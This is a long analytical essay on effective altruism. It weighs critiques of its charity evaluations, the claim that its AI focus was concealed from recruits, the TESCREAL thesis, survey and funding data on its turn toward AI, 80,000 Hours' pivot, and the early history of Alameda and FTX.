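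Crary sees the same imbalance among animal charities. She describes the evaluators as "king-makers" whose ratings push groups to change their missions to get funding. Advocates who object, she says, keep quiet for fear of offending funders. She offers no figures for how often this happens, and people who depend on a funder have reason not to complain in public.

The usual answer is that the alternative is worse. *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024), by the philosopher Eric Schliesser, quotes Pettigrew's complaint that critics of the movement too often offer no workable alternative. Schliesser is willing to assume that GiveWell does more good than harm, but doesn't think this is obvious for the movement as a whole. If donors keep their money because they have no mandate to spend it abroad, poor people lose the nets and gain no power. That is a good reason to keep giving, but it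 doesn't justify giving recipients so little influence over the gifts.

Rubenstein proposes an alternative, a body like GiveWell that would compare charities rigorously but also consider justice, equality and whether the people affected have a say. She doesn't claim to know how it would rank them. She also warns that political giving can leave the people affected with less say than giving bednets does. Women's groups in India changed their programmes to please foreign funders. Activists had supported an American law against "conflict minerals" in order to weaken armed groups in Congo, but American and Congolese activists say it made life harder for the miners. Foreigners who pay for political change in Congo interfere more in how Congolese people govern themselves than foreigners who pay for nets do. Some critics want effective altruists both to attack unjust institutions and to give up power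 over the poor, but these aims often conflict. Deaton's advice avoids most of this problem, because his students would be trying to change what their own governments do.

### If every estimate were right

If GiveWell's figures were exactly correct and included every hidden illness and accident, Wenar would have no case against bednets, though he could still ask GiveWell to tell people about the risks. Deaton and Acemoglu could still argue about the effects on governments, which a count of deaths averted does not cover. The claim that reform would do more good than nets would also survive, because knowing the cost of saving a life does not establish the cost of anything else. But that is a claim about the best use of money, which effective altruists already debate.

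These objections would stand even if estimates of the lives a grant will save were exactly right. Rubenstein could still argue that a donor has no right to decide alone what a poor community needs most. Gabriel could still object to a larger total that leaves out the people who are worst off. Crary denies that a correct count of lives saved settles what anyone ought to do.

Effective altruists could act on much of this criticism. They can look for political reforms as seriously as they look for AI grants, publish harms beside benefits, give extra weight to the worst off, and test whether a programme that worked in Kenya also works in Nigeria. GiveWell could give recipients' views a larger share in its moral weights without changing the rest of its method. Rubenstein's full proposal would require a larger change, because justice and self-government would count even when pursuing them meant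 more deaths. To accept it, MacAskill would have to drop his definition's working assumption that only wellbeing matters. He could do that, but he could not accept Crary's view that "the most good" has no clear meaning, because the project's purpose is to find the most good.

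## The claim that the focus on AI was there from the start

Most critics who reject the method accept that effective altruists first set out to help the poor. After MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* in 2022, many journalists and academics asked how a movement known for bednets had come to care so much about AI. Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student in development policy at the University of Antwerp, argues in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023) that it had cared about AI all along. In Gleiberman's account, the founders put existential risk first from the beginning, and poverty was mainly the cause they showed to the public.

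This argument combines three claims: that concern about AI existed early on, that leaders talked about poverty because it persuaded people, and that they deceived the people they recruited. Leaders could have cared about AI in 2010 without planning their publicity around it, and they could have chosen appealing examples without deceiving anyone.

### How Gleiberman studied the movement

Gleiberman read the movement's online discussions for four years without taking part. She did no interviews because the Centre for Effective Altruism coaches members on how to talk to outsiders, and she expected them to be franker with each other. She collected over 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them, most from between 2006 and 2022. They include tax forms, podcasts and deleted web pages that she recovered from archives. Of the texts, 849 came from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from the utilitarian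 forum Felicifia.

Gleiberman followed links outwards from well-known pages, gave priority on the forums to leaders and to posts about how to present the movement, and did not count how often each view occurred. This is a good way to find out what people wrote, but it cannot establish how many of them agreed. Her definitions also favour her conclusion. She identifies the real movement with its founders, funders and most involved members, and calls people who see it as a way to fight poverty "grassroots" effective altruists, who are only partly inside it. However, she acknowledges that some deeply involved members still put poverty or animals first.

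### Early interest in existential risk

The evidence that leading figures cared about existential risk early is very strong. Toby Ord was working with Nick Bostrom by 2004 and was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2007, when he had the idea for Giving What We Can. Bostrom helped create its first logo. Jason Matheny, whom Ord credits with introducing him to the health measures he used to compare charities, argued in 2006 that reducing existential risk was the most cost-effective way to save lives. Carl Shulman, who became one of the movement's most influential thinkers, set out an agenda on Felicifia in 2007 that Gleiberman considers virtually identical to today's longtermism.

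Nick Beckstead is her most striking example. In 2010 he helped start the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, at Rutgers University, and appeared in the media as someone who gave to the distant poor. He was already discussing existential risk online that year, and in 2011 an extract from his thesis on the subject won a competition run by Bostrom's institute.

Gleiberman's conclusion goes further than this evidence supports. She writes that the founders and core leaders prioritised AI and existential risk from the start, and saw work on poverty as only a first step in converting recruits. But a person can take a cause seriously for years before putting it first, and several of these people gave a good deal of time and money to fighting poverty.

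### Transhumanism and the TESCREAL thesis

A companion paper, *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023), calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, low intelligence and death. In the 1980s and 1990s the best-known of them, the Extropians, were libertarians who wanted new technology as fast as possible. In 2002 James Hughes, who disliked their politics, advised his fellow transhumanists to stress safety and fairness if they wanted public support.

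Transhumanists were also comparing causes by the good done per dollar before GiveWell existed. In 2002 the Singularity Institute asked potential donors whether a small gift would do more good anywhere else. In 2006 the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey argued that curing ageing would save more lives than feeding the hungry, because over 100,000 people die each day of causes that almost never kill the young. Some transhumanists later worked for the movement. Pablo Stafforini, who founded the Argentine chapter of Bostrom's World Transhumanist Association in 2003, later helped MacAskill research *Doing Good Better*.

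Gleiberman therefore has good evidence that longtermism inherited people and ideas from transhumanism. But the Trojan horse claim also requires that someone planned it that way, and she produces no such plan. Hughes was advising transhumanists on their own reputation years before anyone had thought of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru place the movement in a still larger group of ideologies. They call the group TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that people will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon), cosmism (a close relative of Extropianism), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that the values behind much of the race to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They think that racism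 and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those who build it as a result. In their view, the systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps their makers avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because researchers can develop safety protocols for those.

Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Gleiberman quotes notes from 2014 in which two members of the effective altruism movement listed eugenics, cryonics and insect suffering among the subjects that might put newcomers off. The notes show that people in the movement discussed eugenics, but not what they thought of it. An idea's origin is also weak evidence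 of why people hold it now, and someone can fear that AI will kill everyone without having any view on eugenics.

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay by Ozy Brennan, is a detailed reply to the thesis from inside the movement, published in a magazine that began as an Effective Ventures project. Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths. Yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but would both strike a medieval peasant as believers in elections and free speech.

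Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who share some assumptions as if they shared a whole ideology. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Globaia, an educational group that has summarised the paper, notes that not everyone linked to these ideologies holds all the views. It says the thesis is about the ideologies driving the race to AGI. This answers Brennan's objection only if critics stop using the label to predict what a particular person believes.

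Torres also argues that longtermists would harm people alive today for the sake of a future paradise. Brennan replies that the alarming cases are mostly thought experiments of the kind all moral philosophers discuss, and that nobody has carried them out. People who work on AI risk generally expect dangerous AI within decades, so they aren't acting on a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because anyone who expects AI to threaten humanity within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever they think of longtermism. Brennan does concede that effective altruists can be dangerous because, unlike most ethicists, they act on some of their philosophical conclusions.

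This reply is convincing about what effective altruists believe, but it does less to answer the charge that AI companies use the language of safety to escape accountability. A company can do that even if everyone who invented that language was sincere.

### GiveWell and the poverty pledge

Neither Gleiberman's account nor the TESCREAL thesis explains GiveWell well. Jacy Reese Anthis (2022), in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, describes the movement as a merger, between 2008 and 2012, of at least four overlapping communities:

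- the Singularity Institute and LessWrong
- GiveWell and its partner Good Ventures
- Felicifia
- the Oxford organisations

Anthis, who joined through Felicifia, hesitates to call anyone a founder. If that is right, the movement had no single original aim to conceal.

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky publicly argued against funding the Singularity Institute in 2012 and made AI a major priority only in 2016. The organisation that grew into the movement's largest funder was therefore run in its early years by people who found the case for AI work weak.

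Gleiberman quotes one awkward remark by Karnofsky, who said at a board meeting in January 2013 that he had "really never believed" that evidence was the only path to doing the most good, although GiveWell had made its name by recommending proven programmes. His ambitions were clearly wider than GiveWell's public image. But he was talking about standards of evidence, not AI, and GiveWell published the recording on its website.

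The Oxford record also counts against the claim. In 2011 members of Giving What We Can promised a tenth of their income to the organisations best able to "fight poverty in developing countries". A member who gave the whole amount to AI research would have broken that promise. Founders who mainly wanted money for existential risk could easily have left the cause open, as the later pledge does. Gleiberman might answer that the poverty pledge was meant to attract recruits, but it would have kept the pledged money from existential risk by committing members to spend it on poverty for life.

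Interviews offer slight support for this reading. One effective altruist told Taillandier and colleagues that the movement was at first largely about expanding anti-poverty programmes that people believed had strong evidence behind them. The researchers see the later disputes over causes as a real disagreement about what philanthropy should do.

Some insiders also argued for work on global poverty when speaking to other members rather than the public. *Revisiting Why Global Poverty* looks back at a talk from the movement's 2015 conference. The speaker ranked building the movement first and called global poverty the best option for direct work. Seven years later the speaker was unhappy with how the talk had treated existential risk.

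### Why leaders talked about poverty

The best evidence that leaders chose to focus on poverty for its appeal is an exchange on Felicifia in 2011. A high-school student had noticed that High Impact Careers, soon to become 80,000 Hours, always talked about lives saved. A leader of Giving What We Can, writing as "Utilitymonster", replied that this was exactly right, and that the group should talk about lives saved in public, "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk), and direct resources to it later if an excellent opportunity arose.

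The message is early, comes from a leader and describes a deliberate approach. The same leader also called Giving What We Can "explicitly poverty-focused" and guessed that only 10 to 15 per cent of its general membership was heavily interested in existential risk.

MacAskill's best-known remark on the subject is weaker evidence. In 2012 he wrote on Felicifia that new effective altruists tended to start with poverty or animal suffering, then heard the arguments for reducing existential risk and were often convinced. The thread was about donating to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and some readers probably wanted to know whether their money would help with existential risk. MacAskill evidently welcomed the pattern, but his remark doesn't show that he had planned it.

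Other influential people were blunter. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it brought people to "the actual plot", and in 2015 that existential risk could not be the movement's public face. The blogger Scott Alexander, who also supported AI charities, thought in 2015 that people like himself should keep fairly quiet about AI in public. Neither ran the movement's central organisations, but Jonas Vollmer helped to lead one of its fundraising groups, Raising for Effective Giving. He said in 2018 that the group prioritised the long-term future but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities.

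In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism published a model of recruitment borrowed from marketing, called the funnel model. People enter at the top of the funnel when they first hear of the movement. They may then become followers, participants, contributors and finally core members, who devote their careers to its ideas. Anyone who loses interest counts as "leakage". At the time the Centre was concentrating on turning contributors into core members.

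These stages measure commitment, and many organisations that recruit volunteers use something similar. The connection with AI comes from the report on the movement's 2017 survey, which placed poverty at the top of the funnel, as the cause newcomers found easiest to relate to, and AI towards the bottom. Gleiberman argues that vague phrases carry recruits from one to the other, because the words stay the same while the meaning changes:

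| Phrase | Meaning for newcomers | Meaning for core members |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People matter wherever they were born | People matter whenever they are born |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials and measured results | Expected-value calculations from subjective probabilities |
| Doing good | Supporting groups that help the poor | Supporting members who work to protect the future |
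| The most effective charities | Those that GiveWell recommends | Groups working on AI safety and existential risk |

Much of what she calls indoctrination has a simpler explanation, which is that people can move from the first meaning of impartiality to the second because they find the argument convincing. The change in what counts as evidence is harder to defend. A newcomer who joined because of randomised trials has good reason to object when they learn that insiders trust guesses about probabilities.

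Organisers knew about the problem. In a 2019 guide, the EA Hub, a website for local groups, advised members to begin with familiar causes such as poverty and animal welfare, because AI safety could provoke scepticism. It also told them to mention the less familiar causes, so that nobody would feel they had fallen for a "bait and switch".

### Whether anyone was deceived

Leaders did not hide their interest in existential risk. By May 2012, 80,000 Hours had a page about the Future of Humanity Institute in the "causes" section of its public website. MacAskill discussed existential risk on LessWrong under his own name, and in *Where I’m giving and why* he considered donating to a centre that studied it. Even Peter Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do*, which Gleiberman counts among the books that gave the movement its anti-poverty image, ends with a chapter on Bostrom's argument and the Machine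 Intelligence Research Institute. Gleiberman describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight", and she gives no example of money that donors meant for bednets going to AI instead.

But people can mislead without keeping a secret. Someone who read MacAskill's newspaper columns had no reason to search a utilitarian forum for his other views. In 2017 Brennan, who later defended the movement against Torres, complained that many introductory articles used examples from global poverty even though Brennan knew that their authors gave only to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Readers would naturally have assumed that these authors were recommending what they thought best. Every statement about bednets may have been true, but the authors left out where they gave their own money, which a new donor would have wanted to know.

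Members remember their introduction to the movement differently. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016 and agreed with the focus on the far future, was uneasy that public material gave it so little space. With some exaggeration, he compared this to a conspiracy or a church. Another member took several years to accept longtermism and "never felt duped". Sam Hilton, who had organised groups for the movement, had heard complaints that organisers only pretended to be open to newcomers' causes. Nobody has measured how common each experience was.

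MacAskill's publicity for *What We Owe the Future* is a more personal case. He wrote that he had been slow to accept longtermism, that the idea of helping unknown future people had not moved him at first, and that he had tried to write the case that would have convinced him a decade earlier. This may be true, since he could have thought existential risk a good cause in 2012 without accepting that the far future mattered most. But he left out that by 2012 he was already presenting existential risk as one of his organisations' causes, so a reader would have thought the movement took it up much later than it did.

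The documents therefore justify the charge that some leaders and writers presented the movement selectively, to the point of misleading readers in some introductory articles. They do not show that the founders faked their concern for the poor. Gleiberman doesn't claim that they did, and she has "no doubt" that everyone in the movement sincerely believes they are doing good.

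## How far the movement turned from poverty to AI, and why

Global poverty was still the clear favourite cause among respondents to the 2015 EA Survey. By 2024, respondents rated AI risk just as highly. The movement's funding has shifted toward AI less than its members' opinions have, while its best-known source of career advice has shifted further.

### What members want

The EA Survey asks how much priority each cause should get, on a five-point scale from no resources at all to top priority.

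| Survey | People who rated causes | Highest average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | at least 1,687 | Global poverty, then cause prioritisation, AI risk, climate change and biosecurity |
| 2022 | 2,964 to 3,143 | Global poverty and AI risk, with biosecurity close behind |
| 2024 | 1,795 to 1,877 | AI risk and global health, then biosecurity and animal welfare |

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that 62 per cent of respondents considered global poverty a top or near-top priority, while between 44 and 49 per cent said the same of AI risk. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that by 2024 the figure was around 70 per cent for both. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 2019 survey also let people answer that they were unsure, but they suggest that AI caught up with global health without replacing it as a priority.

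The wording of the question matters a good deal. In 2019 global poverty received the most top-priority ratings of any single cause, but the survey listed AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other existential risks separately. Combining these narrowed the gap considerably. When the same survey made everyone pick one broad cause, the long-term future came first with 41 per cent. In 2024 the survey asked how respondents would divide the movement's resources. On average they gave 36.6 per cent to helping people in the near term, 35 per cent to long-term causes, 24.3 per cent to animals and 10 per cent to everything else. (The averages add up to slightly more than 100.)

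The most involved members favour AI more strongly. In 2024 highly engaged respondents gave 38.9 per cent to long-term causes and 29.6 per cent to helping people in the near term, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7 and 45.8 per cent. Engagement predicted priorities much better than age, gender, ethnicity, student status or year of joining. If less engaged people are missing from this opt-in survey, its averages overstate support for AI among everyone with some connection to the movement.

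Animal welfare has gained too, rising steadily since the survey first included it and joining the highest-rated causes for the first time in 2024. Twenty-one per cent of respondents made it a top priority, compared with 15 per cent for biosecurity, but its average rating was slightly lower than biosecurity's because more people thought it deserved only modest resources. Only AI and animal welfare have gained since 2022. Climate change and mental health fell to their lowest ratings so far, and biosecurity declined too.

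### Where the money goes

In November 2026 Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded in remarks published by eNCA that AI safety gets the most emphasis, but said that for many years global health "gets much more money than AI". Two weeks later, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) gave a very different picture. It put Coefficient Giving's grants for 2025 at roughly $840 million, with nearly $490 million going to long-term causes, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development.

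Robinson was talking about the whole movement and Jacobin about one funder. The best figures for comparing them come from Giving What We Can's *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), which estimates how much money went to each cause through a network of more than 70 organisations. The shares are rough and a few organisations did not report, so the dollar amounts below, calculated from those shares, do not add up exactly.

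| Whose money | Total | Global health | Catastrophic risks, including AI | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 2024 | $1.2bn | no estimate | $240m | no estimate |
| Everyone, 2025 | $2bn | $1bn | $600m | $200m |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $1bn | $350m | $500m | $100m |
| Everyone else, 2024 | $550m | $330m | $110m | no estimate |
| Everyone else, 2025 | $1bn | $700m | $100m | $50m |

In 2025, the organisations together gave about five dollars to global health for every three they gave to catastrophic risks, of which AI is only one. Robinson was therefore right, although "much more" describes 2024 better than 2025. Jacobin was right that Coefficient Giving spends more on long-term causes than on global health. Among the other organisations, global health received seven times as much as catastrophic risks.

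Many of these donors probably have little to do with the movement. Moore counts about 86,000 people who gave through these organisations in 2025, some of them more than once, while the movement has only a few thousand committed members. Outside Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, about a fifth of the money went to climate change, which members rate as a low priority. Coefficient Giving's grants are the main evidence of what committed effective altruists do with the funds they control, but measuring what the movement's charities and recommendations achieve requires counting every donor.

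Jacobin's figure for global health is probably too low. It comes from the *EA Grants Database*, a website that compiles grants published by the movement's large funders, who publish some grants late or not at all. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) gives Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 as over $1 billion, not $840 million. *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) reports that it approved more than $400 million that year to help people and farm animals, while Jacobin's numbers leave only $350 million for everything other than the long-term causes. Records of spending on catastrophic risks have had gaps too. A reader of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) noticed that Coefficient Giving's own database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending in that area.

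Moore counts money when an organisation receives it, a weakness in his method that favours Robinson. GiveWell raised far more in 2025 than it passed on. According to GiveWell, it passed on $427 million, of which $128 million came from Coefficient Giving. Counting only what GiveWell passed on would reduce the movement's total for global health to roughly $850 million, still well above the $600 million for catastrophic risks.

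The large increase in funding for AI is recent. Coefficient Giving's total stayed at about $650 million a year from 2022 to 2024. Another reader calculated from Jacco's figures that, over those two years, the movement's grants fell by 13 per cent for long-term causes, 9 per cent for global health and 23 per cent for animals. In 2025 Coefficient Giving's total grew by about half, and the share of all the money Moore tracks that went to catastrophic risks rose from about 20 to 30 per cent. Within Coefficient Giving's long-term grants, Jacco found more money for AI than in the previous five years and about the same for everything else.

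Even Coefficient Giving may spend more on global health than on catastrophic risks in 2026. In July it raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, an increase that its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls "a one-off surge". GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports over $400 million of grants in the first half of the year, almost as much as in all of 2025. Coefficient Giving's spending on catastrophic risks would have to double to stay ahead of the $1 billion. It might, since Coefficient Giving also announced that it was "urgently scaling" its work on AI and biosecurity.

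The gap between how the movement allocates its resources and how survey respondents would allocate them is largest for animals. Respondents would give animals about 24 per cent, but animals get about 10 per cent.

### 80,000 Hours chooses AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but continued to research many others. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. Its main reasons were that AI companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that there was still time to influence the technology before governments settled the rules (80,000 Hours, 2025).

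Its existing articles would stay online, and a book version of its general career guide would still come out. But it would publish very little on topics unrelated to AGI, do "little to no investigation" of other careers, and list jobs outside AI only if they met a higher standard. Work on pandemics or nuclear weapons would still qualify if it helped the transition to AGI go better.

Some members who objected agreed with 80,000 Hours about AI. One, who worked on AI full-time and mostly accepted strong longtermism, thought the case too uncertain for a central organisation to stake everything on it. Another wanted the AI work to have a new name, so that the old organisation could keep the trust it had built over thirteen years. University groups had been sending students who finished an introductory course to 80,000 Hours for advice, but an organiser in Chicago expected to stop. Another member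 felt that sending undecided students there would now be "a bit of a bait and switch". Someone replied that if 80,000 Hours had strong views about where its advice led, it was better to be open about them.

In *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a self-described newcomer thought the decision might be justified but was wary because members had so little say in it. Robinson's chief of staff was sad about what the movement was losing but excited about what 80,000 Hours might achieve. She said the Centre for Effective Altruism would continue to promote the movement's principles rather than a single cause.

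A critic accused 80,000 Hours of saying, in effect, that "the analysis is done". Arden Koehler, who works there, answered that people and organisations have always had to choose some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is a fair defence of specialising, which GiveWell also does. But 80,000 Hours became known for helping people who had not yet chosen a cause, and it now gives those who doubt that AGI is close much less help in finding the best alternative.

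### Changed minds or changed members

One explanation for the turn is that members were convinced by the arguments for putting AI and the long-term future first. If so, many people should have changed causes after joining. In 2019, 42 per cent of the 1,944 people who answered a question about this said they prioritised a different cause from the one they had started with. Of those who had changed, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty and 54 per cent to the long-term future. About a quarter of everyone who answered had therefore left global poverty.

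Few people moved the other way. Of those who chose global poverty when limited to one broad cause, 84 per cent had never changed causes, while 55 per cent of those who chose the long-term future had. Highly engaged members were more likely to have switched. This could be because they had heard more of the arguments, but they had also spent more time among people who already put AI first, and some may have followed their friends.

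Interviews give a better idea of how people changed their minds. Taillandier and colleagues drew on three earlier studies, of tropical diseases, lab-grown meat and transhumanism. For the transhumanism study, Taillandier interviewed 46 people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism between 2016 and 2021, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area and English university cities. The team later added 15 interviews on AI safety. These interviewees were close to the centre of the movement and are not a representative sample.

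A computer science graduate student told the researchers that he had at first rejected the arguments about AI safety because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after "thinking more about population ethics", which concerns the value of people who do not yet exist. A fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute recalled that global health had appealed to effective altruists because they could rank programmes by the cost of saving a life. Adding enormous numbers of future people to the calculation made malaria and deworming look less important. He hoped this was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

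Confidence in global health estimates had also fallen somewhat. Another interviewee said that effective altruists had come to put "more error bars around" their numbers. Taillandier and colleagues note that Giving What We Can lowered its own estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness in 2012, after the errors in the published figure came to light.

Yet members' average priorities can also change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 400 of 1,000 members put AI first and 600 put poverty first. If 300 of those who put poverty first leave, the share who put AI first rises from 40 to 57 per cent. The EA Survey doesn't follow the same people from year to year, so it cannot detect this directly. People who had left also could not report in the 2019 survey that they had kept their original cause.

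The movement seems to attract different people through different channels. In 2019 members of LessWrong were about 20 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar respondents to choose the long-term future. People coached by 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely to do so. Those who had joined through Singer's charity, The Life You Can Save, were 16 points more likely to choose global poverty. The coaching may have persuaded people or attracted those already interested in AI. Together, all the factors Rethink Priorities tested explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in people's choices.

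The evidence that new recruits caused AI's rise is weak. If they had, people who joined recently should favour AI more than longer-standing members do. In 2022 newer members did rate it higher, but they also rated nearly every other cause higher, except animal welfare, and in 2024 the year of joining made no substantial difference. A mass departure of people who care about poverty also seems unlikely, since about 70 per cent of survey respondents still rated global health as a top or near-top priority in 2024. A smaller loss is quite possible, as that survey had far fewer respondents than the one before.

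Selection may matter more in future. In a follow-up survey in the winter of 2023–24, almost a third of respondents thought they would probably not have joined if the movement had not worked seriously on the causes they cared about most. If newcomers hear mainly about AI, many people who would have joined because of its work on bednets or hen welfare will never do so, and later surveys will therefore not include them.

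### Funders and the progress of AI

The large sums for AI depend mostly on one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna, and their advisers. Coefficient Giving provided about five-sixths of the money for catastrophic risks in 2025. Other donors gave roughly $100 million to that cause, about the same as the year before, although their total giving had almost doubled. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a Stanford University centre on philanthropy, that only a little over $200 million of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 came from donors other than her and Moskovitz.

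Some people in the movement noticed the gap early. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told Taillandier and colleagues of "a little bit of a disconnect" with leaders who had become more interested in existential risks. The researcher thought the leaders' interest might seem out of touch to other members.

It is harder to show that funders changed what members believe. Between 2022 and 2024, members' ratings of AI rose even though grants for long-term causes fell, and animal welfare gained support even though its funding dropped by almost a quarter. These figures make it unlikely that members simply adopt their funders' priorities. But two years are not a conclusive test, because money may influence opinion slowly, by paying for jobs, courses and conferences.

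The funders changed their minds too. Holden Karnofsky had argued against funding AI work before he made it a priority. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, joined it to research global health and was "a bit skeptical" of its interest in AI. Even if funders caused the turn, their reasons still need explaining. Their growing wealth explains some of the recent increase in spending, but not why they chose AI. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by about 50 per cent since the end of 2023, and it planned to spend more on all its causes.

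The remaining explanation is that AI itself changed. If members responded to AI's rapid progress, they should have become more concerned about AI in particular, whatever they thought about the distant future. This fits the surveys since 2022 well. Ratings of AI rose while those of biosecurity and nuclear security, which longtermists also support, fell. Agreement that the very long-term future is the most important consideration fell slightly from 46 per cent in 2022, when 37 per cent disagreed. Many of the 70 per cent who rated AI a top or near-top priority in 2024 must therefore have had other reasons. 80,000 Hours also justified its decision mainly with forecasts of when AGI might arrive.

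Longtermism still helps explain the turn to AI. Respondents who agree with it rate AI higher, and those who rate AI highly would give nearly twice as much to long-term causes as other respondents. AI progress also came too late to explain how the turn began. Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours both made AI a priority in 2016. Members' ratings of it rose steadily from 2019 to 2022, and ChatGPT did not appear until the 2022 survey was under way. Leaders and many committed members had been persuaded by arguments to prioritize AI when AI systems could do far less than they later could.

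Taillandier and colleagues think effective altruists' priorities came out of struggles between conflicting moral and economic expectations, rather than a simple move from safe bets to risky ones or the logic of their philosophy alone. This describes the years of their main interviews well, when some members accepted the arguments about AI, others distrusted the numbers, and leaders moved ahead of many of the rest. It is less convincing for the years since 2022, when AI's rapid progress gave doubters a reason to reconsider that did not depend on philosophy. Most likely, argument persuaded the leaders and many active members first, AI progress then convinced more of the others, and Coefficient Giving's money turned the change of opinion into organisations and jobs. The departure of members who preferred other causes may also have contributed, but how much will remain unclear unless someone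 surveys the same people repeatedly, including those who leave.

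## The collapse of FTX and who was responsible

For most of 2022, effective altruists expected a second fortune on the scale of Moskovitz and Tuna's. Sam Bankman-Fried had grown rich by following career advice that the movement gave to students, and he had begun to give his money away through a fund that effective altruists ran. In November his companies went bankrupt, and it emerged that they had been spending customers' deposits.

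### The argument for earning to give

MacAskill defended earning to give in a 2014 paper on "replaceability". He argued that most good jobs have several capable applicants, so taking one often makes little difference. Donating makes more difference, because the next-best applicant would probably have kept the money.

Suppose a graduate can work for a health charity or a bank. At the charity she would save 12 lives a year, but the runner-up for the job would save 10, so hiring her would save only 2 more. At the bank she would earn enough to give away $86,000 a year, which would save 20 lives at GiveWell's figure of about $4,300 per life. She would therefore do ten times as much good at the bank, assuming that whoever would otherwise have taken that job would have given nothing.

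The same reasoning makes harmful jobs look more acceptable. If the bank would do the same damage without her, her working there adds none. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, points out that MacAskill called some of the employers he had in mind "immoral organizations". In Torres's reading, the lesson is that integrity doesn't matter as long as the money goes to approved charities.

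MacAskill's argument has a weakness even on its own terms, because replacement is rarely complete. An extra able applicant lets an industry hire slightly more people, and someone who is better at a harmful job may do more harm in it. In a 2017 article for 80,000 Hours, he and Benjamin Todd advised that, in the vast majority of cases, people should avoid careers whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even if the benefits seem larger. They argued that people misjudge such trade-offs and that harmful work can violate rights, damage a person's character and discredit the causes the person supports. MacAskill had also said by 2015 that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term.

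Ordinary trading jobs were within these limits. But replaceability does not excuse someone who founds a company, because without the founder there would be no job for anyone else to take.

### Alameda and FTX

Bankman-Fried was a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and already a utilitarian when he had lunch with MacAskill in 2012. (TIME puts their first meeting in 2013.) He cared about farmed animals and was thinking of working for an animal charity. MacAskill persuaded him that he could do more by taking a well-paid job and donating, and he joined the trading firm Jane Street Capital.

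In the autumn of 2017, Sam Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They planned to donate half of its profits. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) describes how much Alameda relied on the movement. Nearly all the early staff were effective altruists. The donor Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funded work on AI risk, lent it $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether. TIME's sources said that no ordinary investor would have provided so much so quickly on such favourable terms.

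Within months, the managers had lost confidence in Bankman-Fried. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer at the firm, recalled that they had no clear record of their trades and "didn't know how much money we actually had". Early executives believed he had agreed to hold 40 per cent of the company, but two people told TIME that he had registered himself as its only owner. In April 2018 four executives confronted him in Alameda's office in Berkeley, California. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence and misreporting numbers, and warned that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". They offered to buy him out and threatened to leave if he refused. He refused the next day, and all four resigned, along with about half of the 30 employees.

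Bankman-Fried moved to Hong Kong and rebuilt Alameda with a few loyal colleagues, including Caroline Ellison, who later ran the firm. In the spring of 2019 he started FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies. FTX was supposed to be separate from Alameda.

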